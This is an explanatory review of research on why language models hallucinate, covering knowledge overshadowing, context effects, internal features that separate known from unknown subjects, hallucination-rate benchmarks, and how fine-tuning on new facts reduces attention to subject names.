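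Zhang and colleagues trained models on invented facts. Pairs of prompts shared most of their wording but had different answers, and one answer was 10 to 100 times as common as the other. They measured how often a model wrongly gave the common answer to the prompt with the rarer one, divided by how often it gave the common answer where it was correct. For questions about when events happened, this ratio rose from 46% to 71% in Llama 2 7B as the imbalance grew from 10:1 to 100:1. In Pythia 410M it rose from 17% to 26%.

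In a follow-up with models trained from scratch on random tokens, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, found that the rate grows with the logarithm of three quantities:

- how many times as common the dominant association is
- how long the whole prompt is relative to the part that distinguishes it
- how many parameters the model has

The relationship is logarithmic, so each doubling of any of these adds about the same number of percentage points. This pattern can hold only over a limited range, since the rate can't grow indefinitely.

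The length effect is the most relevant to surrounding text. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", only "singer" separates the question from one about a famous politician, and one model answered "Kim Jong Un". The paper counts seven tokens in the prompt, so the ratio of all tokens to distinguishing tokens is 7 to 1. It also reports a test in which GPT-4o was asked how likely a dead cat in Schrödinger's box was to be alive when the box was opened. GPT-4o answered 0% to a short version but 50% when a longer description of the thought experiment surrounded the word "dead". This is a single example from an older model, but it shows how a model can fail to use a decisive word in the prompt.

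The effect of model size is less certain. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, tracked overshadowing during training in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Each group in their data had 5 to 100 prompts with the same answer, plus one prompt that differed from them by a single token and had a different answer. A model that ignored this token would get only that one prompt wrong.

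Overshadowing rose to nearly 100% early in training and then fell. The common prompts produced most of the training error at first, so the model learned those first. The exceptions then made up a growing share of the error, and the model learned them too. Larger models started to overshadow earlier but also recovered faster, so a comparison between sizes can depend on when training stops. In ordinary pretraining, a model may see a rare fact only a few times, so it may never recover.

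### Missing knowledge or distraction

When a model answers wrongly after misleading text, the text may have changed a correct answer, or the model may have been unable to answer correctly anyway. Llama 3 answered fewer than half of the questions in the 39-relation study correctly even without added text, so its wrong answers there probably include both cases. To tell them apart, researchers need to ask each question without the text as well, and check that the model can use the text when it is the only source.

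Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, did both by comparing two families of models. Pythia models are transformers, which use attention. Mamba models are state-space models, which update a running summary as they process each token and cannot attend back to earlier positions. Both families learned from the same text, split into tokens in the same way, so Sadi and colleagues could form five pairs of similar size, from about 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They compared models built with and without attention, rather than removing attention from a trained model.

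In a test of recall without any context, the two largest models each answered only 3 of 200 difficult factual questions correctly. On 182 of the questions, both models gave false answers. The absence of attention made no visible difference, so these failures mainly reflect missing knowledge. But with scores this low, the test could not have detected a moderate difference in recall.

The second test used 111 easier facts, such as the capital of Australia. Sadi and colleagues placed a false version ("Sydney" for "Canberra") at the beginning, middle or end of a text of 9 or 31 lines, among true statements about other things. In separate prompts they planted the true version, to see whether models could use it for facts they had not known. These are the results for the longer texts:

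| Pair (Pythia / Mamba) | Repeated the false fact: Pythia | Repeated the false fact: Mamba | Used a true fact it had not known: Pythia | Used a true fact it had not known: Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M / 370M | 95% | 51% | 68 of 70 | 43 of 57 |
| 1B / 790M | 97% | 71% | 83 of 84 | 14 of 14 |
| 1.4B / 1.4B | 96% | 29% | 28 of 28 | 4 of 6 |
| 2.8B / 2.8B | 96% | 76% | 16 of 16 | 7 of 8 |

Across both text lengths, the largest Pythia model repeated the falsehood in 650 of 666 prompts and the largest Mamba model in 566. The difference remained for facts that both models had answered correctly without any text, where missing knowledge can't explain the errors. With the longer texts, Pythia repeated the falsehood in 264 of 279 such cases and Mamba in 210.

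Mamba's resistance could still come partly from trouble picking up information from the text. Two of the Mamba models failed to use a noticeable share of the true facts, and the check on the largest used only eight facts. Mamba's answers also depended more on where the planted line appeared. In the longer texts, the largest Mamba model repeated the false fact 79% of the time when it came first, 63% when it was in the middle and 87% when it came last, while Pythia stayed between 94% and 98%. Sadi and colleagues acknowledge that Mamba may have more trouble picking up a planted line when it competes with a stored fact. The two families also differ in more than attention, so we can't attribute the whole gap to attention from this experiment.

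Mamba's answers depended partly on what the model already knew. Across the four larger pairs, Mamba models repeated 67% of the false capitals but only 35% of the false authors of well-known books. Sadi and colleagues suggest that the link between a book and its author is stronger. Pythia's rate was also lowest for authors, but it was still 83%.

In the smallest pair of models, Pythia 160M used the planted true fact in only 25 of 106 cases and Mamba 130M in 41 of 96. Wrong answers from these models may come from a failure to read out a value from the prompt, so Sadi and colleagues leave this pair out of their conclusions about distraction.

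A model's own earlier words are also part of the surrounding text. In a second study, Sadi and colleagues took 111 answers in which an instruction-tuned model had stated a false fact and then built further claims on it. Most came from the 7-billion-parameter ALLaM-2, and the others from GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.6-27B. When the researchers replaced the first false fact with the correct one and let the model continue, the share of answers with later errors fell from 93% to 48%. Replacing it with a different false fact helped about as much, so the wording of the first error influenced what followed. But the error itself came from missing knowledge, since the models got only 2 of 111 right when asked the original question afresh.

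### When the text should win

Text that contradicts a model's stored facts is often right. For example, a document may report that a footballer has changed clubs since the model's training ended. A model that still answers with the old club is wrong, even though it recalled a fact about the subject that was once true. Following the context is therefore an error only if the user wants the truth and the context is irrelevant or false.

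Sadi and colleagues' experiment measures how readily a model adopts a false statement, but it doesn't show that the transformers failed at the task. The prompts began with two worked examples that asked the model to answer only from the text, so a Pythia model that answered "Sydney" was following the instruction and a Mamba model that answered "Canberra" was not. Sadi and colleagues also note that resisting context is a disadvantage when the context is the better source.

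Related text can also help without containing the answer. Niu and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 8B completed "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words such as "love" and "football", but that its top answers included "Spanish" when the prompt followed a sentence saying that the primary language in Russia is Russian. The added sentence showed that the answer should be the name of a language. This is the same influence that produces "Japanese" after a mention of Honda.

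Models also make the opposite error of giving a stored answer when they should use the document. The NQ-Swap benchmark tests this by replacing the original answer in a passage with another name, which the model should then give. In Zhang and colleagues' 2025 tests, Llama 2 7B Chat gave the new name for only 8.5% of questions. Exact-match scoring may understate how often it used the new name, but the contrast with Pythia's 96% shows how much the use of context varies with the model and the task.

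Zhang and colleagues raised the score to 26.8% with a method that strengthens neglected parts of a prompt. It removes words in turn to find one whose absence hardly changes the predictions, then gives each candidate answer a new score:

score = log P(answer with the word) − log P(answer without the word)

Suppose a model is asked for an African researcher in machine learning, and "Bengio" has a probability of 0.40 with the word "African" and 0.50 without it. Another name has a probability of 0.02 with the word and 0.01 without it. The natural log of the ratio is −0.22 for "Bengio" and 0.69 for the other name, so the method picks the other name. The method favors answers that depend on the neglected word, whether that word belongs to the subject or to a document, and it cannot check whether the document is true.

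A warning signal has the same limit. If it responds whenever an answer depends more on the added text than on the subject, it will flag the footballer's new club as readily as "Japanese" for a French film.

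## Why does a model answer about a subject it does not recognise?

A model that has stored nothing about a subject can still base an answer on the wording of the question, the form of the name or the surrounding text. Developers train chatbots to decline to answer in such cases, which works only if something inside the model differs between subjects it has stored facts about and subjects it hasn't. Researchers have found such differences in several models. But a model can also recognise a name without having stored the fact needed to answer, and some models seem to answer by default.

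### Features for known and unknown subjects

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for these differences in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that learn to rewrite a model's internal vector as a sum of a few parts:

vector ≈ fixed offset + activation 1 × direction 1 + activation 2 × direction 2 + …

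An autoencoder has thousands of these directions, called features. Training penalises it for using many at once, so almost all activations are zero for any given vector. The few active features often correspond to something a person can identify in the text.

The researchers took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and asked the model about their attributes. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded the rest. They then scored each feature at the last token of the subject's name:

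separation score = share of unknown subjects that activate the feature − share of known subjects that activate it

A feature that is active for 80% of unknown subjects and 5% of known ones would score 75 percentage points. To find features for known subjects, they reversed the subtraction. They wanted features that work for every type of subject, so they judged each feature by its lowest score across the four types.

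The best features were in the middle layers, from about layer 9 in the smaller model. The top "unknown" feature is active for Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist, and for the song "Turquoise Submarine". It is also active for two slightly altered famous names, "Michael Joordan" and the film "20 Angry Men", while the "known" feature is active for the real versions. Ferrando and colleagues also tested 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, and the "unknown" features were more active for these.

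The researchers acknowledge that the labels are imprecise, because a model can guess attributes of a subject it doesn't know. The features also respond to the subject as a whole, so they can't show whether the model has stored the particular fact needed to answer a question.

### What the features do to refusals

To find out whether the features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues added them to the model's vectors, a method called steering:

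new vector = old vector + strength × direction of the feature

The experiment added the "known" or "unknown" feature to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, at the end of the subject's name and at the tokens that close the user's message. For each type of subject, the test had 100 questions about unknown subjects. The unmodified model refused some of them, and with the "unknown" feature it refused nearly all. With the "known" feature, it refused slightly fewer than normal. For example, the model normally declines to answer a question about Wilson Brown, but with the "known" feature it made up an answer. With the "unknown" feature, it refused a question about a famous player.

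The added vectors were about twice as long as the model's own, so this experiment shows what the features can do when strongly amplified. A second test gives better evidence of their normal role. The researchers changed the model's weights so that no component could write in the direction of the "unknown" feature, and refusals fell sharply. Steering had weaker effects in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

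The autoencoders learned their features from the base model, before it was trained as a chatbot. The base model could therefore already recognise subjects, and chat training seems to have linked that recognition to refusal. Recognition is much more weakly linked to the model's answers about its own knowledge. When asked whether it was sure it knew a subject, the model favoured "Yes" even for unknown subjects, and steering changed this only slightly.

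### Recognition changes attention to the name

The recognition features also affect the heads that carry attributes from the subject to the last position. In Gemma 2 2B, two such heads, in layers 18 and 20, attended more to the subject's last token when the subject was known. A head calculates how much attention to give a position by comparing a "query" from the receiving position with a "key" computed from the vector at the other position. The subject's vector contains the recognition features, so they could change the key and therefore the attention weight.

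Steering experiments support this explanation. Adding the "unknown" feature at the end of a name reduced these heads' attention to the name, even for a well-known subject, and adding the "known" feature increased their attention. Ferrando and colleagues found similar shifts in the upper layers of the two larger models, though the "unknown" features had subtler effects in Gemma 2 9B.

This gives a reason to expect low attention to the subject before some made-up answers, because an unfamiliar name activates a feature that reduces the relevant heads' attention to it. But the experiment measured attention weights, not contributions. It also doesn't show that the drop in attention causes refusals, since both could be separate effects of the same feature. And if attention depends on recognising the name, the model should still attend strongly to a famous person's name when asked about a detail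 of their life it doesn't know.

Some information about likely errors reaches the end of the prompt. Ferrando and colleagues studied Gemma 2B, an older chat model, on questions it did not refuse. They examined the marker that opens the model's turn, just before the answer. One feature there responds to text about undisclosed things, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. Its activation separated wrong answers from correct ones with an AUROC of 0.73, so the model sometimes answers even though its internal vectors contain a sign that it may be wrong.

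### Refusal as the default

In Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, the evidence suggests that refusal is the default and a familiar name switches it off. The chat format activates a group of features for being unable to answer, whatever the question is about. Features that respond to names in general activate a second group, for unfamiliar names. If the model recognises the subject, other features suppress both groups, and it answers.

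Claude does not recognise the name Michael Batkin and declines to say which sport he plays. The word "sport" activates features that favour naming a sport, but features for refusal outweigh them. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for a known subject suppress the refusal, and Claude answers "Basketball". When researchers activated features for known answers in the Batkin question, Claude named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

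Outside the chat format, the same model continues "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". This is just a plausible continuation, like "London" for Adam Doe. Chat training adds a mechanism that can block such guesses.

This account is incomplete. Activating the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make Claude refuse the question about Jordan, and other interventions worked only when researchers made them much stronger than the features' normal activations.

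### A familiar name and a missing fact

If recognising a name suppresses refusal, a model can answer incorrectly when it recognises the person but lacks the requested fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it said it could not name one with confidence.

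Several features for known subjects and answers were active for Karpathy, though less strongly than for Michael Jordan. When researchers substantially suppressed these features, the refusal features became more active and Claude eventually declined to answer. Recognising the name therefore seems to have blocked the refusal, although this is a single case.

The answer was a reasonable guess, since Karpathy works on deep learning and the paper is one of the best known in that field. As with "Chicago" for Obama, low attention to the name would probably not be a warning sign.

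### Models that answer by default

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, challenges the idea that refusal is always the default. The study tested Qwen3-1.7B on 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema, covering well-known facts, obscure facts from before the model's training data ended, and later events. The obscure questions are important because a model should ideally refuse them if it can't recall the answer, even though nothing in their wording suggests that they are too recent.

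The model answered 235 questions correctly, answered 402 wrongly and refused 147. It refused only questions about later events, and nearly all of those questions name a year. It got about two thirds of the obscure questions wrong and refused none of them. For instance, when asked who won Best Actor at the 1968 Oscars, it confidently named the wrong actor (the winner was Rod Steiger).

This model therefore seems to refuse because of a cue that the question is too recent, not because it fails to recognise the subject. But the date can't be the whole explanation, because the model answered most of the recent questions, usually wrongly. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal vectors was also 9.6 percentage points better at separating refusals from wrong answers to these questions than one given only the question.

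Kazei then searched for relevant features with an autoencoder that describes each vector using 50 of 32,768 features. One feature favours "As", the word that opens refusals such as "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". It was active in every refusal and in 49% of wrong answers. Kazei found no comparable feature for wrong answers, and the features most associated with them concerned topics and phrasing. Kazei concludes that this model answers by default, and that this default produces a confabulation when the fact is missing. The search could have missed a feature because it used a single autoencoder, which captured only about half of the variation in the vectors.

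In another experiment, Kazei either added a direction associated with refusal to the vector at the last position or subtracted it. The table gives the results for 30 questions of each kind, with the size of the change relative to the length of the model's original vector.

| Original response | Push | Opened with typical refusal words | Final response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 0.9 towards refusal | 97% | 30% refusals |
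| Refusal | 1.2 away from refusal | 0% | 77% wrong answers |
| Correct answer | 1.8 towards refusal | 100% | 53% still correct |
| Correct answer | 1.2 away from refusal | 0% | 93% still correct |

Most wrong answers stayed wrong even when the response began like a refusal. For example, the model could write "As of 2024" and then state a false fact. Forcing the opening word produced about the same share of refusals as changing the internal vectors. Preventing refusals mostly produced wrong answers, so the refusals had not been blocking correct answers. In this model, the direction controls how the response opens but has little effect on whether the model can produce the correct fact.

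Other small models behaved very differently on the same questions. Llama 3.2 3B refused 475 of the 487 recent questions that it failed to answer correctly, or 97.5%. The share was a little over a third for Qwen and in between for Gemma 2 2B. All three answered 30–32% of the full set correctly, so the amount of knowledge in each model doesn't explain the difference.

Kazei attributes the difference between Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gemma to post-training. Llama 3's developers looked for questions that the model answered confidently but wrongly, and trained it to refuse them. The reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no equivalent procedure. But Gemma 2's developers did include examples that encourage refusals, as Ferrando and colleagues point out, so the three differ in how, and how much, they were trained to refuse.

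Kazei classes Gemma and Llama with Claude as models that refuse by default. The evidence for Llama is how often it refuses, which doesn't establish the mechanism. Gemma refuses less often when its "unknown" feature is disabled. That is consistent with the feature being active until a familiar name suppresses it, but also with it being inactive until an unfamiliar name activates it.

The models also differ in how well their internal vectors predict whether an answer will be right. On PopQA, a set of questions about subjects of varying popularity, a classifier that used Llama's vectors scored 25 percentage points higher than one that used only the question. The gap was 4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 6 for the larger Qwen3-4B. A detector that works well on one family of models may therefore have much less information to use in another.

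### Relations that supply an answer for any name

The relation a question asks about also affects whether a model answers when it does not recognise the subject. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) invented 200 subjects for each of 15 relations and asked a question about each subject. For example, they asked which constellation the star "Bolo-03459" belongs to, which country "Tedoso Hall" is in and who runs "Dalete Systems". Of the 3,000 subjects, 2,995 had no match in Wikipedia or Wikidata.

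They put the questions to chat versions of Gemma 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. Because the subjects were made up, every specific answer counted as a hallucination. They then compared each relation's hallucination rate with how "linear" the relation was inside the model.

A relation is linear if one formula, the same for every subject, approximately turns the subject's vector into the vector of the right answer:

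predicted answer vector = W × subject vector + b

W is a matrix of numbers and b is a fixed vector. Lu and colleagues fitted both to three quarters of the real facts available for a relation and tested them on the rest. They measured success with the cosine, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles:

linearity = average of [cosine(predicted answer, right answer) − cosine(subject, right answer)]

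If the subject's vector has a cosine of 0.05 with the right answer's vector, and the formula raises this to 0.95, the score for that fact is 0.90. In the paper's examples, the country of a landmark scores 0.94 and the constellation of a star 0.92, while a company's chief executive scores 0.62.

The more linear a relation was, the more often the models made up an answer. The correlation was between 0.58 and 0.84 in the four main models. It was 0.90 in a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters and 0.58 in one with 123 billion, so the pattern isn't limited to small models. But each correlation is based on only 15 relations, so its exact size is uncertain.

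Lu and colleagues suggest that a general formula can be applied to any vector, including the one for "Tedoso Hall", even though the model has stored nothing about it. The formula leads to the region of the model's internal space where countries are, so the model answers "United States". Without such a formula, the model depends more on what it stored about the individual subject. If it stored nothing, it has no easy way to produce an answer and may be more likely to refuse. It can still make something up, as when one model named "Golan Vekstein" as the head of Dalete Systems.

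They also examined false answers about real subjects. For more linear relations, these answers were more often of the right type, such as the wrong country for a landmark (correlations of 0.75 to 0.82). For less linear relations, models more often invented names that belong to no known person. When models did answer, they were also more accurate on linear relations. Linear structure may therefore help a model both learn facts and make up plausible falsehoods.

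None of this proves that the formula produces the answers. Lu and colleagues fitted it to real facts and did not test whether models apply it to the invented names. Relations also differ in other ways, such as how often the answer is one of a few common ones. For example, "United States" could be the model's usual answer when asked for a country. Controls for this suggested that linearity also matters, but they couldn't fully separate the two explanations.

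If the explanation is right, the model could read the vector for "Tedoso Hall" as usual, so its attention to the name would not have to be low.

### How often current models guess

The models in these experiments are mostly small, but large commercial models also answer many questions they should decline. The testing company Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. The current version has 3,000 open-answer questions, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking*, and models can't use search or other tools.

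Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version. It instructed models to answer only if they were confident and told them that declining was better than giving a wrong answer. The "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model did not answer correctly:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly correct + declined)

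If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 30, its rate is 10/40, or 25%. Recent results range widely:

| Model | Results published | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 2026 | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October 2026 | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | October 2026 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 2026 | 11% |
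| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 4% |

The November figures come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and the October figures from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at their maximum reasoning effort and Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort.

A model with a high rate can still know a lot. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly. Its rate of 11% applies to the remaining 42%, so it gave wrong answers to about 5% of all questions. Artificial Analysis also gives each model an overall score, which in the original version was the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. If that still holds, Claude Opus 5.5's score of 48 implies that it got about 65% right and 17% wrong. It would then have given more correct answers than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also more than three times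 as many wrong ones.

A low hallucination rate doesn't require much knowledge either. In an earlier set of results from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, with only about 1 billion parameters. General ability is also a poor guide to the rate. In 2025, Jackson and colleagues found that GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy (39%) but had a hallucination rate of 81%.

These rates measure behaviour, not the mechanism behind it. Gemini 4 Argon's rate could be low because the model recognises gaps in its knowledge better, because its training made refusal more common, or because it checks its answers while reasoning. The questions also differ from those about invented people. One asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and a model may well recognise coal coke without having stored the number. Many of the wrong answers could therefore come from models that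 recognised the subject but lacked the fact, as with Karpathy's paper, but checking this would require access to the models' internals.

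## Can training teach a model to ignore the subject, and can this be undone?

Once a model has learned to continue text, developers fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as questions with good answers. This can make the model worse at recalling facts it has already stored, even if every answer in the set is true. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, trace the problem to attention. Because the model has stored little about obscure subjects, training on questions about them teaches it to answer from the question's wording and neglect the subject's name. It then also neglects the names of subjects it has stored facts about.

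### Fact salience and attention imbalance

Ghosal and colleagues prove this for a transformer small enough to analyse with algebra. It has one layer, one attention head and no MLPs. Each prompt has two tokens: the subject, and a token that stands for a question such as "What is this person's occupation?" The question token comes last, and from there the head divides its attention between the two. If the subject's share is p, each possible answer gets the score

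score = p × (score from the subject) + (1 − p) × (score from the question)

Fact salience is the score the right answer gets from the subject alone, so it measures how firmly the model has stored the fact. Salience grows at least in proportion to how often the fact appears in the training text, under some limits on the size of the parameters. Nobody knows how to compute salience in a large model, so Ghosal and colleagues use the subject's popularity instead.

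Attention imbalance means p is so low that the question's part of the score decides the answer. Suppose the occupation question gives a score of 3 to "actor", its most common answer, and 0 to everything else. If the person is a dancer whose occupation has salience S, "dancer" scores S × p and "actor" scores 3 × (1 − p). "Dancer" wins if p is greater than 3 / (S + 3). This threshold is 1/3 for a well-known dancer with a salience of 6, and 0.6 for an obscure one with a salience of 2.

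| Attention share of the subject | "Dancer", salience 6 | "Dancer", salience 2 | "Actor" | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4.2 | 1.4 | 0.9 | Both |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | Only the well-known dancer |
| 0.3 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 2.1 | Neither |

In every row, the model has both facts stored and only the attention differs. Ghosal and colleagues prove more generally that changing only the attention can make some answers wrong in a model of this kind that initially answers every question correctly. Restoring the original attention would then correct those answers.

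### How one obscure fact affects every subject

Each step of fine-tuning adjusts the parameters to make the training answer more likely. Raising p replaces some of the question's part of the score with the subject's part. This helps if the subject points to the right answer more strongly than the question does. To compare them, Ghosal and colleagues calculate a relevance for each token:

relevance = (the token's score for the right answer) − (the token's average score over all answers, weighted by the model's current probabilities)

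If the subject's relevance is higher than the question's, the step raises p. If it is lower, the step lowers p.

Vanessa Angel is a well-known actor in their data, and Edwin Wallock is an obscure one. Suppose the salience of the occupation is 6 for Angel and 2 for Wallock, p is 0.5, and the only competing answer scores 0. For Wallock, "actor" scores 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5, a probability of 92%. The question's relevance (0.23) is higher than the subject's (0.15), so training on Wallock lowers p. For Angel, "actor" scores 4.5, a probability of 99%. The subject's relevance (0.07) is now higher than the question's (0.03), so training on her raises p.

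The head calculates p from two numbers, one for how well the question token matches the subject and one for how well it matches itself. A training step that lowers p reduces the first number and increases the second. The first number is specific to Wallock, but the second is used for everyone whose occupation the model is asked about. Each step on Wallock therefore slightly lowers attention to the dancers too, and the effect accumulates over many steps. Training on Angel raises attention to everyone.

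If Wallock had been a dancer, the question would have pointed to the wrong answer. Its relevance in the formula would have been negative, and the step would have raised attention to the name. So in this example, an obscure fact lowers attention to subjects only if the wording already makes its answer likely.

When Ghosal and colleagues fine-tuned such a one-layer model, attention to the question token approached 1 and accuracy fell steeply. They also trained models from scratch on an artificial language in which some subjects appeared far more often than others. Fine-tuning on the most popular subjects gave about 10% better accuracy than fine-tuning on the least popular, even though the models had already memorised all the facts. The gap shrank with longer pretraining, which gives models time to learn rare facts as thoroughly as common ones.

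### A test with matched answers

In real data, popular and obscure subjects may have different kinds of answers, which could explain a difference in results between models fine-tuned on one or the other. Ghosal and colleagues therefore built PopQA-Controlled from questions about countries, sports and occupations. They kept only questions with the most common answer for each relation (USA, soccer and actor) and split them into halves with popular and obscure subjects. They fine-tuned models on one half or the other, then tested the models on questions with different answers. A model that had learned to always say "actor" would get all the occupation questions wrong.

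Accuracy was 44.5% after training on the popular half and 37.4% after training on the obscure half. The two models did about equally well on the most popular fifth of the test subjects, but the model trained on the obscure half did worse on less popular ones. This is what we would expect from the threshold example, because a moderate loss of attention to the subject changes the answers only for weaker facts. It also rules out the explanation that each training set simply helps with subjects of similar popularity.

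They measured subject attention in a Llama model with 7 billion parameters as the largest attention weight on any token of the name, averaged over the heads in each layer. After the first few layers, the model trained on the obscure half attended to the names noticeably less than the other model did. Both models answered the same questions, so the length and position of the names can't explain the difference. But attention weights don't measure how much information the heads moved.

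Both fine-tuned models also did much better than the original model, which scored 20.1%. Training on obscure facts was therefore less useful than training on popular ones, but not harmful overall. The attention results have the same limit, because they compare the two fine-tuned models only with each other.

The pattern also appeared with ordinary training sets. On history questions from the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, Mistral 7B scored 68.7% after training on the half of the data most familiar to it, 59.4% after training on the other half, and 67.4% after training on all of it. On two sets of short factual questions, training on a random half worked almost as well as training on the most popular half. That fits the idea that including some well-known subjects can offset the effect of obscure ones.

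### Facts that are new to the model

The obscure facts in these experiments were probably in the model's earlier training data. Fine-tuning can also introduce facts that are new to the model. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using Google's PaLM 2-S. The model learned new facts much more slowly than it learned to answer questions about familiar ones. As it learned the new facts, its accuracy on other questions fell roughly linearly with the number it had learned. After 50 passes through a training set of only new facts, it answered 56% of the test questions that it had reliably answered before.

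Stopping the training early avoided most of this damage. Replacing the new answers with "I don't know" also helped, though the model then answered fewer than 60% of the questions. Training on facts that the model got right some of the time gave the highest overall accuracy, 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for facts it always got right. Training only on the best-known facts, as the work on salience might suggest, is therefore not always best.

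Accuracy also fell for seven relations that did not appear in the training set. The one-layer model can explain this only if different questions end in the same token, such as a question mark, because a change in attention spreads from one question to another through the last token they share. Gekhman and colleagues did not measure attention, so their results could have other explanations.

### Three thousand invented people

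Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, measured both accuracy and attention while controlling exactly what the model knew. Their dataset, Biography-Reasoning, contains 3,000 invented people with names such as Darreus Hsiao, each with a birth year, death year, university and major. The main experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 28 layers.

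The researchers first taught the model facts about 2,000 of these people through short biographies, each reworded up to 50 times. They used 1,000 of them as known people for fine-tuning and kept the other 1,000 for testing. The unknown facts were about a third group of 1,000 people, whom the model had never seen. Any drop in accuracy on the test people therefore means the model got worse at recalling facts it had already learned.

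In the baseline, all the fine-tuning questions were about known people. The researchers then switched one type of question, such as year of birth, entirely to unknown people and left the other three types alone. Accuracy on the switched type fell by 56% on average, relative to the baseline. For years of birth, it fell from 54.9% to 25.2%. Accuracy on the other three types fell by only about 1%, probably because the training set still contained questions of those types about known people. Accuracy on real-world questions from Wikidata fell by 9%.

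Known examples also protected accuracy on the switched type itself. When unknown people replaced only some of the known ones, accuracy declined slowly and fell sharply only when unknown people made up a large share. But when that type had no known people left, even a small number of unknown people lowered accuracy a lot. A developer who filters out most of the new facts in a dataset could therefore still have a problem if some kind of question has only new facts left.

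Dang and colleagues measured the attention weight on the person's name just before the model produced the fact, averaged over layers 12 to 24, where attention to names was highest. As the share of unknown people grew, attention to names fell along with accuracy, and both fell faster when no known people of that type remained. They found a similar link with real questions from Wikidata.

The drop in accuracy was at least as large in bigger models. For the switched type, it was 50% in Llama 3.2 1B, 81% in Qwen3 8B and 74% in Qwen2.5 32B. The two larger models had a gentler training schedule, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Teaching the new facts as plain text before fine-tuning did not reliably avoid the problem. When that training involved many small updates, accuracy on years of birth was 1.9%, compared with 41.9% for a model trained the same way on known people.

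The one-layer model doesn't explain these results very well. In that model, attention moves to the question because it helps predict the answer. But the invented years of birth were random numbers between 1800 and 1980, so the question's wording was little help in predicting them. Dang and colleagues suggest instead that the model wrongly ties new facts to the words around the name. Similar words in another question could then trigger the same behaviour.

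### Errors spread through shared wording

To test how far the problem spreads, Dang and colleagues also used 12 reasoning tasks that required the model to recall a fact and then use it. One task was to say whether a person's birth year was odd, and another was to say whether two people's majors belonged to the same field. They switched one task at a time to unknown people. Accuracy on that task fell by 31 percentage points on average. Accuracy fell next most on simple factual questions and hardly changed on other reasoning tasks, even those that used the same attribute.

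Shared wording could explain this order. The simple questions about the same attribute shared 73% of their words with the switched task, compared with 62% for other reasoning tasks about that attribute. Attention to names also fell most on the tasks where accuracy fell most.

The effect on simple questions was uneven, however. Accuracy on questions about majors was 29.7% in the baseline and ranged from 15.7% to 35.5% after the switches, depending on which reasoning task now involved unknown people. It fell most with the task that compared two people's majors, as shared wording would suggest. But it fell almost as much with a task about years of birth, so wording is only part of the explanation.

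### Ending the training with familiar facts

Dang and colleagues' repair, KnownPatch, moves a small set of questions about known people to the end of fine-tuning, after the questions about unknown people. Developers only need to pick out a few facts that the model clearly knows, which is easier than finding every new fact in their data.

The researchers tried this in the worst case, with only unknown people in the earlier part of the training, and compared it with training on the same questions in random order. A final set that made up 5% of the data recovered much of the lost accuracy. With 20%, the model came close to one trained only on known people, and did slightly better than that model on the real-world questions.

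KnownPatch also helped when the final set left out one type of question. Accuracy on that type still improved substantially, although the model had seen it only with unknown people, and attention to names recovered too. The final questions contained nothing about the test people, so the model must still have had the facts about them stored, at least in part, and the damage was to its ability to recall them.

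This suggests that the order of training matters as well as its content, but it doesn't show that attention caused the recovery. A few familiar questions at the end of training could restore attention to names and also repair other parts of recall.

### Does the loss of attention cause the errors?

To test the causal claim, Dang and colleagues added a KL-divergence penalty during training to keep the outputs of the attention layers nearly fixed while the model learned about the unknown people. The penalty made the new facts harder to learn, so they allowed up to ten passes through the data and stopped once the model answered more than 95% of the training questions correctly.

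The model then made fewer errors about facts it already knew, as expected if changes in attention had caused the errors. But on one test set, errors fell even though attention to the names dropped further, so lower attention weights can't be the whole cause. One possible explanation is that a head's output also depends on the content it moves, so the output can stay the same while the weight falls. The penalty may also have prevented other harmful changes.

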